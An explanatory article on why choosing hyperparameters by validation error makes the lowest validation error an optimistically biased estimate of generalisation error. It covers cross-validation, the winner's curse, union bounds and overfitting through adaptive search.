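# Why a validation set used to choose hyperparameters no longer gives an unbiased estimate of generalisation error

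## What a validation error measures, and when it is unbiased

In machine learning, a validation set is data that an analyst withholds from training and uses to compare settings of a learning algorithm. The analyst trains a model under each setting, measures each model's error on the withheld examples and keeps the setting with the lowest error. Each error is a sound estimate of that model's error on new data before the analyst compares them, but the lowest one tends to be too low, because the analyst uses the same examples to choose the setting and to measure its error.

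### Parameters, hyperparameters and three sets of data

A supervised learning algorithm takes examples, each an input paired with its correct answer, and returns a model, which is a rule that predicts the answer for new inputs. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 product reviews, each marked positive or negative, and wants a model that classifies future reviews.

Training sets a model's parameters, which are numbers such as the weight a classifier attaches to each word. Hyperparameters are chosen before training starts. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) describes them as variables that control how the algorithm behaves. Examples are the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and the regularisation strength (how heavily training penalises large parameters). A configuration is one complete setting of the hyperparameters.

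The choice of hyperparameters can matter as much as the kind of model. Franceschi and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Yogatama and colleagues on Amazon reviews of electronics. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, reached 91.56% accuracy after a search over seven hyperparameters, while the best neural network in the comparison reached 92.22%.

The analyst cannot choose a configuration by its error on the training data. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, shows why with the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new point by majority vote of its closest training examples. The number of voting neighbours is a hyperparameter. With one neighbour, the training error is zero, because the closest training example to any training example is itself. Minimising training error would therefore select one neighbour, however badly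 that rule did on new points.

The data is therefore usually split three ways. The analyst fits the parameters on the training set, chooses among configurations on the validation set, and keeps the test set for the final measurement. The validation and test sets are both held out from training, and the test set also plays no part in choosing. With 10,000 reviews the split might be 8,000, 1,000 and 1,000. Some authors swap the names "validation" and "test", so it is worth checking how a given paper used each set. Seldin advises shuffling the data before splitting, in case the file has some hidden order, unless the order carries information. If tastes and vocabulary drift over time, training on older reviews and validating on newer ones gives a more realistic error estimate.

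### Generalisation error, and what "unbiased" means

The quantity the analyst wants is the generalisation error: the expected error of a model on new examples drawn from the same distribution as the data. Write $f$ for the model, $(X, Y)$ for a new example with its correct answer, and $\ell$ for the loss, a number that measures how bad a prediction is. Then

$$\mathrm{err}(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big].$$

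For a classifier the usual loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, which makes $\mathrm{err}(f)$ the probability of a mistake on the next review. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows the distribution. What the analyst can compute is the average loss on $n$ held-out examples:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(X_i), Y_i).$$

When those examples form the validation set, this is the validation error.

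An estimator is a rule for computing a guess at an unknown quantity from a sample. It is unbiased if its expectation, the average of its guesses over all the samples that could have been drawn, equals that quantity. Unbiasedness concerns only this average, so a single guess from an unbiased estimator can still be far off.

The validation error of a model $f$ is an unbiased estimate of its generalisation error if $f$ is fixed before anyone looks at the validation data. Since $f$ is fixed and each validation example $(X_i, Y_i)$ comes from the same distribution as a new example, the loss on each one has expectation $\mathrm{err}(f)$. The validation error $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f)$ is the average of these losses, so its expectation is also $\mathrm{err}(f)$.

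The proof holds whether the model is good or bad, and even when $n = 1$. It does not require the examples to be independent of one another, although the standard error calculation below does.

The proof does need $f$ to stay fixed while the validation examples vary. A trained model is random, since a different training set would have produced a different model, but this does not affect the proof. Given the training set, $f$ is fixed, and the validation examples, which had no influence on it, still follow their original distribution. If they had influenced $f$, the first step of the proof would fail, because the validation samples that lead to this particular $f$ would contain disproportionately many examples on which it does well.

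Seldin tests whether a validation error is unbiased by asking if the model would change when one held-out example is replaced with a fresh one. If it would not, the two examples are interchangeable with respect to the model, and the average loss on each is the same. If it would, the error is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased. The one-nearest-neighbour rule fails this test on its own training data, because replacing any training example changes the rule.

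The model must therefore not depend on the examples used to score it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a study of what benchmark scores can support, lists this independence first among the conditions for inferring a model's performance on unseen data. Training on the scoring examples violates it directly. A discussion of cross-validation by the German organisation appliedAI lists less direct violations, which include using those examples to select input features, tune hyperparameters or choose a method for filling in missing values. The final model then depends on the scoring examples even if the training code never uses them.

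The second condition is that the held-out examples come from the distribution the model will face in use. A model's error on reviews of kettles, for example, may be a poor guide to its error on reviews of novels. Tuning does not cause this mismatch, and a cleaner split of the data does not fix it.

### How far one validation error can stray

Seldin points out that the error on a single validation example is an unbiased estimate of the generalisation error, but almost useless because it can only be 0 or 1. At the other extreme, training on one example and validating on all the others gives an excellent estimate of the error of a poor model. Every split trades the quality of the estimate against the quality of the model, and Seldin thinks there is no golden rule for the proportions.

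The standard error measures the spread: it is the standard deviation of the estimate over repeated samples. For a classifier whose true error is $e$, each held-out example is a coin flip that comes up "wrong" with probability $e$, and such a flip has variance $e(1-e)$. If the $n$ flips are independent, the variance of their average is $1/n$ of that, so

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{e(1-e)}{n}}.$$

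With a true error of 20% and 1,000 validation reviews, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.8 / 1000} \approx 0.0126$, or about 1.26 percentage points. About 95 in 100 such validation sets would give an error between 17.5% and 22.5%. With 100 reviews the standard error is 4 points, and with 4,000 it is half of 1.26 points. The analyst does not know $e$ and uses the observed error instead.

A fixed model's validation error will be below its generalisation error on some validation sets and above it on others, but these deviations cancel on average.

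### Cross-validation

Holding out 1,000 reviews for validation leaves 1,000 fewer for training. Cross-validation uses each example for both. In k-fold cross-validation, the analyst splits the data into $k$ equal parts, called folds, trains on all but one of them, measures the error on the fold left out, and repeats this until each fold has been left out once. The configuration's validation error is the average over the held-out folds. If the analyst sets aside 1,000 of the reviews as a test set and splits the other 9,000 into ten folds, each of ten models trains on 8,100 reviews, and each of the 9,000 is scored by a model that did not train on it. This takes ten training runs for each configuration. After choosing a configuration, the analyst normally trains a final model with it on all 9,000 reviews.

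That last model is not among the ten that produced the error, so it is not obvious which error the average estimates. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) puts "the" in quotation marks because researchers use "generalisation error" for two quantities. One is the error of a particular trained model, as in the formula above. The other is the average error of the models that a configuration would produce from different training sets of the same size.

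Cross-validation comes closer to estimating the second quantity, the average error over training sets. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, proved this for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise of constant variance. In that setting, given the inputs, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the true error of the model fitted to the full data. It therefore provides no further information about whether this training set produced a better or worse model than usual. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues argue that the gap between the two quantities is often negligible when building confidence intervals, but that it can be substantial for flexible methods such as random forests with many input features.

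If a configuration is fixed in advance, its cross-validation error is an unbiased estimate of its generalisation error at the smaller training size, here 8,100 reviews. Models usually improve with more data, so this estimate slightly overstates the error of a model trained on all 9,000. Efron and Tibshirani (1997) call cross-validation "nearly unbiased" for this purpose, and add that its low bias often comes with high variability.

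The variability is also harder to measure than on a single held-out set. The usual formula for the standard error gives 0.42 points for 9,000 scored reviews, but it assumes that the losses are independent, which they are not. Any two of the ten models share eight of their nine training folds, and each review that scores one model helped to train the other nine. Bates and colleagues simulated a classification problem with 90 observations and 1,000 features, and computed 90% confidence intervals for the error from the usual formula. The intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of 10%, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. The regularisation strength was fixed throughout, so tuning did not cause the extra misses.

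Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, models the dependence between folds with a single correlation shared by every pair, and concludes that raising the number of folds, $k$, need not add evidence when that correlation is strong. To illustrate with ordinary statistics, the average of ten quantities with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair is about as precise as the average of 1.8 independent ones.

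### Choosing a model and assessing it

Held-out data can be used to choose among candidate predictors or to measure how well the chosen predictor performs. Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, called the first use "cross-validatory choice" and the second "cross-validatory assessment". He preferred "assessment" to "validation", which he thought had "a ring of excessive confidence". Holding data back was already an old practice, and Stone cites a 1931 study in which Larson split a sample at random to see how much a regression's apparent fit shrank on data not used to fit it. He also describes a "cautious statistician" who sets aside a random part of the sample unseen, "plays without inhibition on what is left", and then relies on the set-aside part for an unbiased judgment.

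Stone recognised that when cross-validation is used to choose a model, assessing that choice requires a second layer of held-out data. His procedure, which he called a "two-deep" analysis, is an early form of nested cross-validation. It removes one item, makes the whole choice by cross-validation on the rest, scores the result on the removed item, and repeats this for every item. Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, credit him as the first to clearly separate choosing a model from assessing it. Forty years after Stone's work, they still found a tendency to report the cross-validation error used to select a model as that model's performance.

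Choosing a configuration demands less of the validation data than estimating its error, because only the order of the candidates matters. If the 1,000 validation reviews happen to be easy, every configuration's error drops, but their order may well stay the same. Comparisons on shared examples are also more precise than the individual errors. Suppose two classifiers have errors of 20% and 21%, and on 5% of reviews exactly one of them is right. On 1,000 shared reviews, the difference between their errors has a standard error of about 0.7 points, against roughly 1.8 if each had its own validation set. An analyst can therefore test one configuration after another on the same validation set and still learn which ones are better. A single comparison does not make the validation set useless for later ones, but further search can eventually make the chosen configuration worse, and *Overtuning in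 Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studies when this happens.

Assessing a classifier requires the actual value of its error, and even a single comparison between classifiers can bias the estimate. Seldin calls this one of the most conceptually difficult points about validation. Suppose the analyst trains a nearest-neighbour classifier on the training set for every possible number of neighbours, then picks the number with the lowest validation error. Each classifier on its own passes the swap check, so its validation error is unbiased. The chosen classifier fails the check, because replacing a few validation reviews with fresh ones could change which number of neighbours has the lowest error.

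## Why the lowest of many validation errors is too low

The bias is easiest to see in a case small enough to write out in full. Two classifiers are each wrong on half of all inputs, and they make their mistakes independently of each other. An analyst has a single validation example. The analyst tests both classifiers on it and keeps the one with the lower error, tossing a coin if they tie. Four outcomes are equally likely:

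| Classifier A | Classifier B | Error of the one kept |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 0% |
| right | wrong | 0% |
| wrong | right | 0% |
| wrong | wrong | 100% |

The analyst reports an error of 0% in three cases out of four and 100% in the other, which averages 25%. But whichever classifier the analyst keeps will be wrong on 50% of new inputs, so the optimistic bias is 25 percentage points, even though each classifier's own validation error averages exactly 50%.

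With a second validation example, each classifier has an error of 0%, 50% or 100% with probabilities of a quarter, a half and a quarter, and the lower of the two errors averages 31.25%. More data therefore reduces the bias, in this case from 25 points to about 19. Adding classifiers increases the bias. With ten such classifiers and one example, the reported error is 100% only if all ten are wrong, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the reported error averages about 0.1%.

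Seldin compares the problem to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. Each poor archer has a small chance of hitting the bullseye, so with enough of them, one probably will. That archer is then chosen and shoots as badly as usual in the competition.

### The general proof

Suppose the analyst compares $K$ configurations. Write $m_i$ for the validation error of configuration $i$ and $\mu_i$ for its generalisation error. The analyst trains all $K$ models before looking at the validation data, so each validation error is unbiased: $\mathbb{E}(m_i) = \mu_i$.

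On any validation set, the lowest of the errors is no higher than the error of configuration 1, or of configuration 2, or of any other. Averaging over validation sets preserves this, so $\mathbb{E}(\min_j m_j) \le \mathbb{E}(m_i) = \mu_i$ for every $i$. Since it is true for every configuration, it is true for the one with the lowest generalisation error. Now write $\hat\imath$ for the configuration that the analyst chooses. Its generalisation error cannot be lower than the lowest one available. Putting these together,

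$$\mathbb{E}\big(\min_i m_i\big) \;\le\; \min_i \mu_i \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big(\mu_{\hat\imath}\big).$$

The left end is the average error the analyst reports, and the right end is the average error the chosen model will actually have. The optimistic bias is the difference between them.

All three quantities differ if, in the toy case, classifier A is wrong on 40% of inputs and B on 60%. Both are wrong on the validation example with probability $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$, so the reported error averages 24%. The best available classifier has an error of 40%. The analyst keeps A 60% of the time, so the classifier kept has an average error of $0.6 \times 40\% + 0.4 \times 60\% = 48\%$. Of the 24-point bias, 16 points come from chance in the lowest score and 8 from sometimes choosing the worse classifier.

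Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis (2018), in *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation*, prove the left-hand inequality in much the same way and call only the gap between its two sides the bias, which would be 16 points here. An analyst who has to report how the chosen model will do needs the full 24 points.

The proof does not require the errors to follow a normal distribution or the configurations to be independent, and $K$ can be as small as two. The decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2006) studied the same effect in choices between business or policy options and named it the optimizer's curse. Statisticians also call it the winner's curse.

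### When there is no bias

van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, worked out exactly when the lowest validation error is unbiased for the lowest generalisation error. (He states the result for maxima, which is the same problem with the signs reversed.) It happens only if every configuration that is truly best also has the lowest validation error with probability one. A single configuration satisfies this trivially. Two equally good configurations satisfy it only if they tie on every validation set, which in practice means that they make the same number of mistakes every time.

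Even then, the chosen model can be worse than reported. If an inferior configuration sometimes ties with the best one and the analyst sometimes picks the inferior one, the right-hand inequality is strict and some bias remains.

Cross-validation trains its models on less data than the final model is trained on, which tends to make the reported error slightly too high. Selecting the lowest error pushes it down, and the inequality does not determine which effect is larger.

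Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, consider data in which the labels have nothing to do with the inputs. If the two classes are equally common, every model has a true error of 50%, however much data it trained on. The only bias in the lowest cross-validation error then comes from selecting it. That error averages at most 50%, and less if the configurations' errors can differ.

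When the features help predict the outcome, the extra error from training on fewer observations during cross-validation can outweigh the downward bias from choosing the lowest error. In one of their simulations, with 400 observations and 100 features, the lowest cross-validation error for nearest neighbours averaged 29.1%, slightly above the 28.4% error on new data.

### The chosen model and its validation examples

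The bias also appears if we look only at the validation sets that lead to a particular choice. In the first toy case, both classifiers are wrong half the time. Suppose there are eight runs, two for each outcome in the table. The analyst keeps classifier A in both runs where only A is right, in one of the two where both are right, and in one of the two where both are wrong. A is wrong in one of these four runs, so its error is 25% on the validation examples that lead the analyst to choose it, compared with 50% on all examples.

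In general, the chosen configuration $\hat\imath$ is a function of the validation data. A new example has no influence on the choice, so even given that the analyst chose configuration $i$, it is still a random draw from the original distribution, and its expected loss under model $i$ is still $\mu_i$. The validation examples did influence the choice, so knowing that the analyst chose configuration $i$ gives information about them, and they are no longer a random sample for evaluating model $i$.

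The validation sets on which model $i$ wins usually contain too many examples that it gets right, but this is not true for every configuration. Suppose one configuration wins only when the validation set is unusually hard, because it does better than the others on hard examples. When it wins, its validation error may well be above its generalisation error. The inequality guarantees only that the winner's validation error is no higher than its generalisation error on average over all the choices the analyst might make.

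By the same reasoning, using separate data for choosing and scoring removes the bias. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, apply this to systems that generate several candidate answers, have an automated judge score them and return the highest scorer. They note that the best score can rise with the number of candidates even when all the candidates are equally good on average. Choosing the winner with one set of scores and evaluating it with an independent set gives an unbiased evaluation, because the first set's scores don't change the expected value of any candidate's score in the second.

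They also prove that once the selection uses all the scores available, no formula applied to those scores alone gives an unbiased estimate in every case. One fresh score for the selected configuration is enough to get an unbiased estimate.

### How large the bias is for 100 equal configurations

Suppose the analyst with 1,000 validation reviews has 100 configurations, all with a generalisation error of exactly 20%. Suppose also that their validation errors are independent, which is unrealistic but a useful starting point.

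Each validation error is an average of 1,000 losses, so it approximately follows a normal distribution centred on 20%, with the standard error of 1.26 points computed earlier. By symmetry, the lowest of $K$ draws from this distribution falls, on average, as far below the mean as the highest rises above it. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives this distance as 1.54 standard deviations for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. The lowest of 100 validation errors will therefore be, on average, $2.51 \times 1.26 \approx 3.2$ points below 20%, or about 16.8%.

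Since all 100 configurations are equally good, choosing among them neither helps nor hurts, and the whole gap between the lowest validation error and the true error is optimistic bias. An analyst who started from a default configuration with an error of about 20% would appear to gain three percentage points by tuning, even though the new configuration was no better.

The next table changes one thing at a time.

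| Configurations | Validation reviews | Correlation between errors | Average lowest error | Optimistic bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 16.8% | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 18.1% | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 19.0% | 1.0 point |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 19.0% | 1.0 point |

The bias grows slowly with the number of configurations, because the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws is at most $\sqrt{2 \ln K}$. Going from 10 to 100 configurations adds 1.2 points, and going from 100 to 200 adds only another 0.3. Most of the bias comes from the first few dozen comparisons.

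More validation data shrinks the bias in the same proportion as the standard error, so halving the bias takes four times as many reviews.

Correlation of 0.9 happens to have the same effect as ten times as much data. To see why, split each validation error into a part common to all the configurations and a part specific to each one. The common part reflects how hard this particular validation set is. It raises or lowers all 100 errors together, so it has no effect on which one is lowest, and it averages to zero over validation sets. Only the specific part can make one configuration look better than an equally good rival. With a correlation of $\rho$, the specific part accounts for a share $1-\rho$ of the variance, so

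$$\text{bias} \approx d_K \sqrt{\frac{(1-\rho)\,e(1-e)}{n}},$$

where $e$ is the common error rate and $d_K$ is the tabulated distance (2.51 for 100 configurations). A correlation of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the variance, which is also what ten times as many reviews would leave.

### Why the errors are correlated

Validation errors on a shared set are almost never independent, because some examples are easy for every model and others are hard for every model. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured this for 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs. All 66 were right on 27.8% of the images, and all 66 were wrong on 4.7%. An average pair of models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. If models with the same accuracies made mistakes independently, that figure would be 62%.

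Agreement of 85% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, which would cut the bias in the example with 100 configurations from 3.2 points to 2.0. These 66 classifiers included quite different designs, and configurations of one algorithm can agree more often than they did, particularly when they differ only by a small change in regularisation strength.

The correlation between two classifiers can be easier to picture as $q$, the share of reviews on which exactly one of them is right. If both have an error of 20%, $q$ is 3.2% when their correlation is 0.9 and 32% when they are independent. The formula for the bias then becomes $d_K\sqrt{q/(2n)}$, which no longer contains the error rate. An analyst can estimate $q$ by counting the validation reviews on which exactly one of two models is right, and so get a rough idea of how much bias to expect.

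However, high agreement between accurate models does not necessarily mean that they are near-duplicates. Mania and colleagues also looked at models from an automated search over neural network designs on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark. Twenty models picked at random from that search had a mean accuracy of 96.8% and agreed, in the same sense, on 97.5% of images. Two models this accurate would agree on about 94% of images even if their mistakes were independent, so the correlation is again about 0.6.

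### Why one clearly better configuration shrinks the bias

According to Tsamardinos and colleagues, the size of the bias depends on the number of configurations, the correlation between them, the sample size and how far the truly best configuration is ahead of the rest.

Suppose that one of the 100 configurations has a generalisation error of 15% and the other 99 stay at 20%, with independent validation errors on 1,000 reviews. The lowest validation error among the 99 is typically about 16.8%, which is usually not low enough to beat the better configuration. The analyst chooses the better configuration about 93% of the time, and the average bias falls from 3.2 points to about 0.4. The bias is smaller because the winner is usually chosen for its lower generalisation error rather than for a lucky validation score.

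Smith and Winkler (2007) show the same effect for three options in a correction to their earlier paper, whose simulation contained an error that made the bias look smaller. When the options are equally good, the average gap between the estimated and true value of the chosen option is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates. The gap falls to 0.54 when the options' true values are one standard deviation apart, 0.21 at two and 0.07 at three. The chance of choosing the best option rises from 33% to 98% over the same range.

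With 1,000 reviews and an error near 20%, the validation error has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. So three configurations would have to be nearly four points apart for the bias to almost disappear. Late in a tuning project, the leading configurations often differ by much less.

Bad configurations add almost nothing to the bias. If the analyst adds 90 configurations with an error of 40% to ten with an error of 20%, the 90 will almost never have the lowest validation error, so the bias stays about the same as with ten. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, base their statistical method on this. The bias is worst with many close competitors, and their correction shrinks towards zero as the gap between the winner and the others grows. The number of configurations tried therefore overstates the problem when most of them are much worse than the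 best. For the same reason, 100 equally good, independent configurations are an extreme example, and van Hasselt describes identical, independent candidates as a worst case.

### "It is only one number"

Some practitioners doubt that tuning a single hyperparameter could do any harm. A neural network may have millions of parameters, all fitted to the training data, and the analyst uses the validation data to set only one number, such as the learning rate.

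The bias depends on how many models the analyst compares and how much they differ, and a single hyperparameter can take many values. *Hyperparameter tuning and risk estimates* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) describes an algorithm with hyperparameters as a family of algorithms, one for each setting, so trying 100 learning rates means comparing 100 algorithms.

The lecture slides *Nested Resampling* demonstrate this with a hyperparameter that has no effect. The classifier ignores its inputs and guesses at random between two equally common labels, so its generalisation error is 50% at every setting. The demonstration tries 100 values of the hyperparameter and records the lowest cross-validation error so far, which is averaged over 50 repetitions. This lowest error falls steadily below 50% as more values are tried, and it falls furthest with the least data. In one illustration with 200 examples, a single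 run had an error of 48%, and the best of ten runs had 45%. The order-statistics formula predicts that the lowest error will average 44.6% for ten runs and 41.1% for 100.

The objection is partly right. If an analyst tries 100 closely spaced values of a real hyperparameter, the 100 models will be nearly identical, their errors will be highly correlated and the bias will be small. Seldin makes the same point about his archers, saying that the "richness" of the set of candidates matters and that a plain count overstates it when they are similar. But the useless hyperparameter in the slides produced new random guesses at every setting. Something similar happens in practice when an analyst trains a model from several random starting points, each set by a single seed, and keeps the model with the lowest validation error.

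### "The model never trained on the validation data"

The validation reviews influenced the result because they determined which of the 100 models became the final one, even though none of the models used them to fit its parameters.

Training a classifier means searching through possible parameter values for one with a low error on the training examples. Choosing the model with the lowest validation error from 100 trained models is the same kind of search, with far fewer candidates. The chosen model's validation error is too low for the same reason that training error is too low.

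The length of the list matters in practice. A flexible model can often fit its training data perfectly, so its training error may be close to useless as an estimate of generalisation error. Choosing among 100 models can only exploit the differences between those 100. In the example above, that lowered the reported error from 20% to 16.8%, which is misleading but still far more informative than a training error of zero.

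### A guarantee for configurations fixed in advance

A standard argument gives an upper limit, which holds with high probability, on how wrong one particular result might be. The average bias does not measure this.

It starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities can stray from its expectation. For one fixed classifier and $n$ independent validation examples, the probability that the validation error differs from the generalisation error by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With $K$ classifiers, the probability that at least one of them strays that far is at most the sum of the $K$ separate probabilities, or $2Ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This step is the union bound. Setting the result equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

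$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, all $K$ validation errors are within $\varepsilon$ of the corresponding generalisation errors. The bound therefore holds for the selected configuration, however the analyst chose it.

For 100 configurations, 1,000 reviews and $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is about 6.4 points. If the winner's validation error is 16.8%, the analyst can be 95% confident, in this sense, that its generalisation error is below 23.2%. The margin would be 4.3 points with a single configuration and 8.0 with 10,000. Like the average bias, it depends on the number of configurations only through a logarithm.

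Cesa-Bianchi uses the same argument to bound how much worse the chosen configuration can be than the best one on the list. The chosen configuration may look up to $\varepsilon$ better than it is, and the best one up to $\varepsilon$ worse, so the true error of the chosen configuration is at most $2\varepsilon$ higher than that of the best one, or 12.9 points here.

The margin of 6.4 points is twice the average bias of 3.2, partly because the bias is an average over validation sets, while the margin has to hold for 95% of them and for all 100 configurations at once. If the analyst knew that every configuration's true error was 20% and used the normal distribution, meeting that requirement would take a margin of about 4.4 points. The other two points arise because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any error rate, including 50%, where validation errors vary most, and because the margin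 it gives is wider than necessary even at 50%.

The formula above can greatly underestimate how many models can be tested for a given margin of error. Mania and colleagues calculated how many classifiers an analyst could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still have 95% confidence that every measured accuracy was within one percentage point of the truth. The formula allows about 550. When they kept the union bound but replaced Hoeffding's inequality with exact probabilities for models with 75.6% accuracy, the number rose to 257,397.

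The union bound is still somewhat loose because it adds the probabilities as if two models' validation errors were never both far from their true errors on the same validation set, which often happens with similar models. Mania and colleagues raised the number about fourfold again by accounting for the measured agreement between models. For the analyst with 100 configurations, a correlation of 0.9 cuts the average bias to one point but leaves the simple margin at 6.4 points.

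The guarantee also requires the analyst to fix all $K$ configurations before seeing any validation error. A grid of values written down in advance meets this requirement, and so does a list of values drawn at random. The guarantee does not cover an analyst who looks at the first ten results and then decides what to try next. For that case, the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a guarantee that is exponentially worse in the number of models.

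## Searches that learn from earlier validation errors

Grid search and random search both satisfy the condition for the fixed-list guarantee. In a grid search, the analyst picks a few values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination. In a random search, the analyst sets a range for each hyperparameter and draws configurations at random from those ranges. In both, the validation errors determine which configuration wins but not which ones the analyst tries.

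In an adaptive search, earlier validation errors influence which configuration comes next. Someone tuning by hand who gets a low error with a learning rate of 0.01 will probably then try 0.008 and 0.012. Bayesian optimisation automates this. It fits a statistical model to the configurations scored so far, uses it to predict which untried ones are likely to do well, scores one of them and refits the model. Some agents built on language models rewrite the training code itself after each score.

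### Why counting the configurations tried is no longer enough

The 6.4-point margin for 100 configurations relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which applies only to a classifier chosen without using the validation examples. In an adaptive search, the second configuration depends on the first validation error, and therefore on the validation reviews. If a few of those reviews had been different, the analyst might have tried a different second configuration.

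An adaptive search can also bias the validation errors of individual configurations. In a random search, each configuration's validation error is unbiased, and only the lowest one is too low on average. An adaptive search moves towards settings that happen to do well on this validation set, so the later configurations' errors may already be too low before the analyst selects the best one.

The union bound still works if the analyst counts every configuration that the search could have tried on any validation set. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) arranges these configurations as a tree, with the first configuration as the root. On 1,000 reviews, the first configuration can make 0 to 1,000 mistakes, and each of these 1,001 results could lead to a different second configuration. Each of those could lead to 1,001 different third ones. If the search follows a fixed rule, that rule determines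 the whole tree before anyone sees the validation data, so the union bound applies to it. But after 100 steps the tree can contain about $1{,}001^{99}$ configurations, and the margin of 59 points is too wide to be useful.

The margin depends on the logarithm of the number of configurations. This logarithm is $\ln K$ for a fixed list, but for the tree it is roughly $K \ln n$, which grows in proportion to the length of the search.

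The tree is smaller when the search gets less information. Suppose the analyst learns only whether each of the 100 configurations beat the best one so far, and at most five do, including the first. The tree then has about 3.9 million possible winners, and the margin is 9.7 points. Blum and Hardt's rule for competition leaderboards uses this idea.

### A majority vote on coin-flip labels

Blum and Hardt give an example in which an adaptive analyst gets a far lower validation error than any fixed list would give, so a 59-point margin may not be due only to a loose proof.

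Suppose that the correct labels of the 1,000 validation reviews are coin flips with no connection to the text. Every classifier then has an error of 50% on new reviews. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Generate 100 random labellings, each of which marks every review positive or negative by a coin flip.
2. Obtain the validation error of each labelling.
3. Reverse every label in any labelling with an error above 50%, so that an error of 51.5% becomes 48.5%.
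4. Label each review by a majority vote of the 100 labellings.

The standard error of each validation error is 1.58 points. The lowest of the original 100 errors is on average 2.51 standard errors below 50%, at about 46%. If an analyst picked the labelling with the lowest error, that error would therefore have an optimistic bias of about four points.

The vote does much better on the validation set, with an error of about 40%, although its error on new reviews is still 50%. A normally distributed quantity is on average 0.80 standard deviations from its mean, so after step 3 the average labelling has a validation error 1.26 points below 50%. Each of the 100 votes is therefore right with probability 51.26% on any one validation review. The number of correct votes averages 51.26, with a standard deviation of 5, so the majority is right about 60% of the time.

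Choosing the best labelling uses only one of the 100 scores, whereas the vote combines information from all of them. Each score shows whether its labelling agrees with the hidden labels slightly more or slightly less often than chance.

In Blum and Hardt's version, the analyst discards the labellings with errors above 50% instead of reversing them. In the same example, this leaves about 50 votes and gives an error of about 43%. They tested it with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the scores. The reported error fell steadily as the number of labellings grew, while the error on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) calls the same construction the "majority attack".

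The analyst could have written down all 100 labellings in advance, so only the final vote depends on any scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) point out in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that a single round of adaptivity is enough to make ordinary averages unreliable. With about as many scores as examples, an analyst can recover nearly all the data. In this example, the analyst can score one labelling, then change one label at a time, rescoring each time. The error falls by 0.1 points if the new label is right and rises by 0.1 points if the old one was. After 1,001 scores the analyst knows every validation label and can report an error of zero.

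### Two rates of growth

For a fixed list of $K$ configurations, the gap between the lowest validation error and the true error grows at most like $\sqrt{\log K / n}$. For the majority vote, the gap is about $\sqrt{K/n}/\pi$ when $K$ is well below $n$. Schröder (2024) gives both rates in a master's thesis, *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, and calls the second a very pessimistic view once the number of models approaches the number of held-out examples.

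With 1,000 coin-flip labels, the two rates give these average errors:

| Labellings scored | Lowest single error | Error of the vote | Error on new reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.6% | 46.9% | 50% |
| 100 | 46.0% | 40.0% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 44.9% | 21% | 50% |

With ten labellings there is little difference. With 1,000, the vote's bias is more than five times as large.

With 100 labellings, the analyst needs about 16,000 reviews to keep the bias of the best single labelling to one percentage point, and would need about 100,000 to do the same for the vote. With 1,000 labellings, these numbers rise to about 26,000 and a million.

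Blum and Hardt designed this worst case to overfit. It needs candidates that differ at random on every review, and an analyst who combines them using only their scores. A search over learning rates and regularisation strengths can overfit much less this way, because each model has learned from the training data and the search can change it only through a few numbers. Dwork and colleagues also showed that adding noise to the reported scores can prevent most of the overfitting, even when the analyst is trying to overfit.

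Combining candidates by their validation scores is not harmful in itself. Some automated tuning tools average the predictions of models from several of the best configurations, which reportedly generalises better than using one. The models have learned real patterns, and averaging cancels some of their errors.

### Bayesian optimisation compared with random search

In a later paper with the same title as the thesis, Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn measured how much adaptivity matters in ordinary tuning. They compared random search with Bayesian optimisation on 29 binary classification, 19 multiclass classification and 16 regression data sets. The searches chose a learning algorithm and its data preparation as well as the hyperparameters. They ran each search 100 times on each data set, trying 250 configurations per run. For data sets with more than 3,000 examples, they used 1,000 for training,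 500 for validation and the rest for testing.

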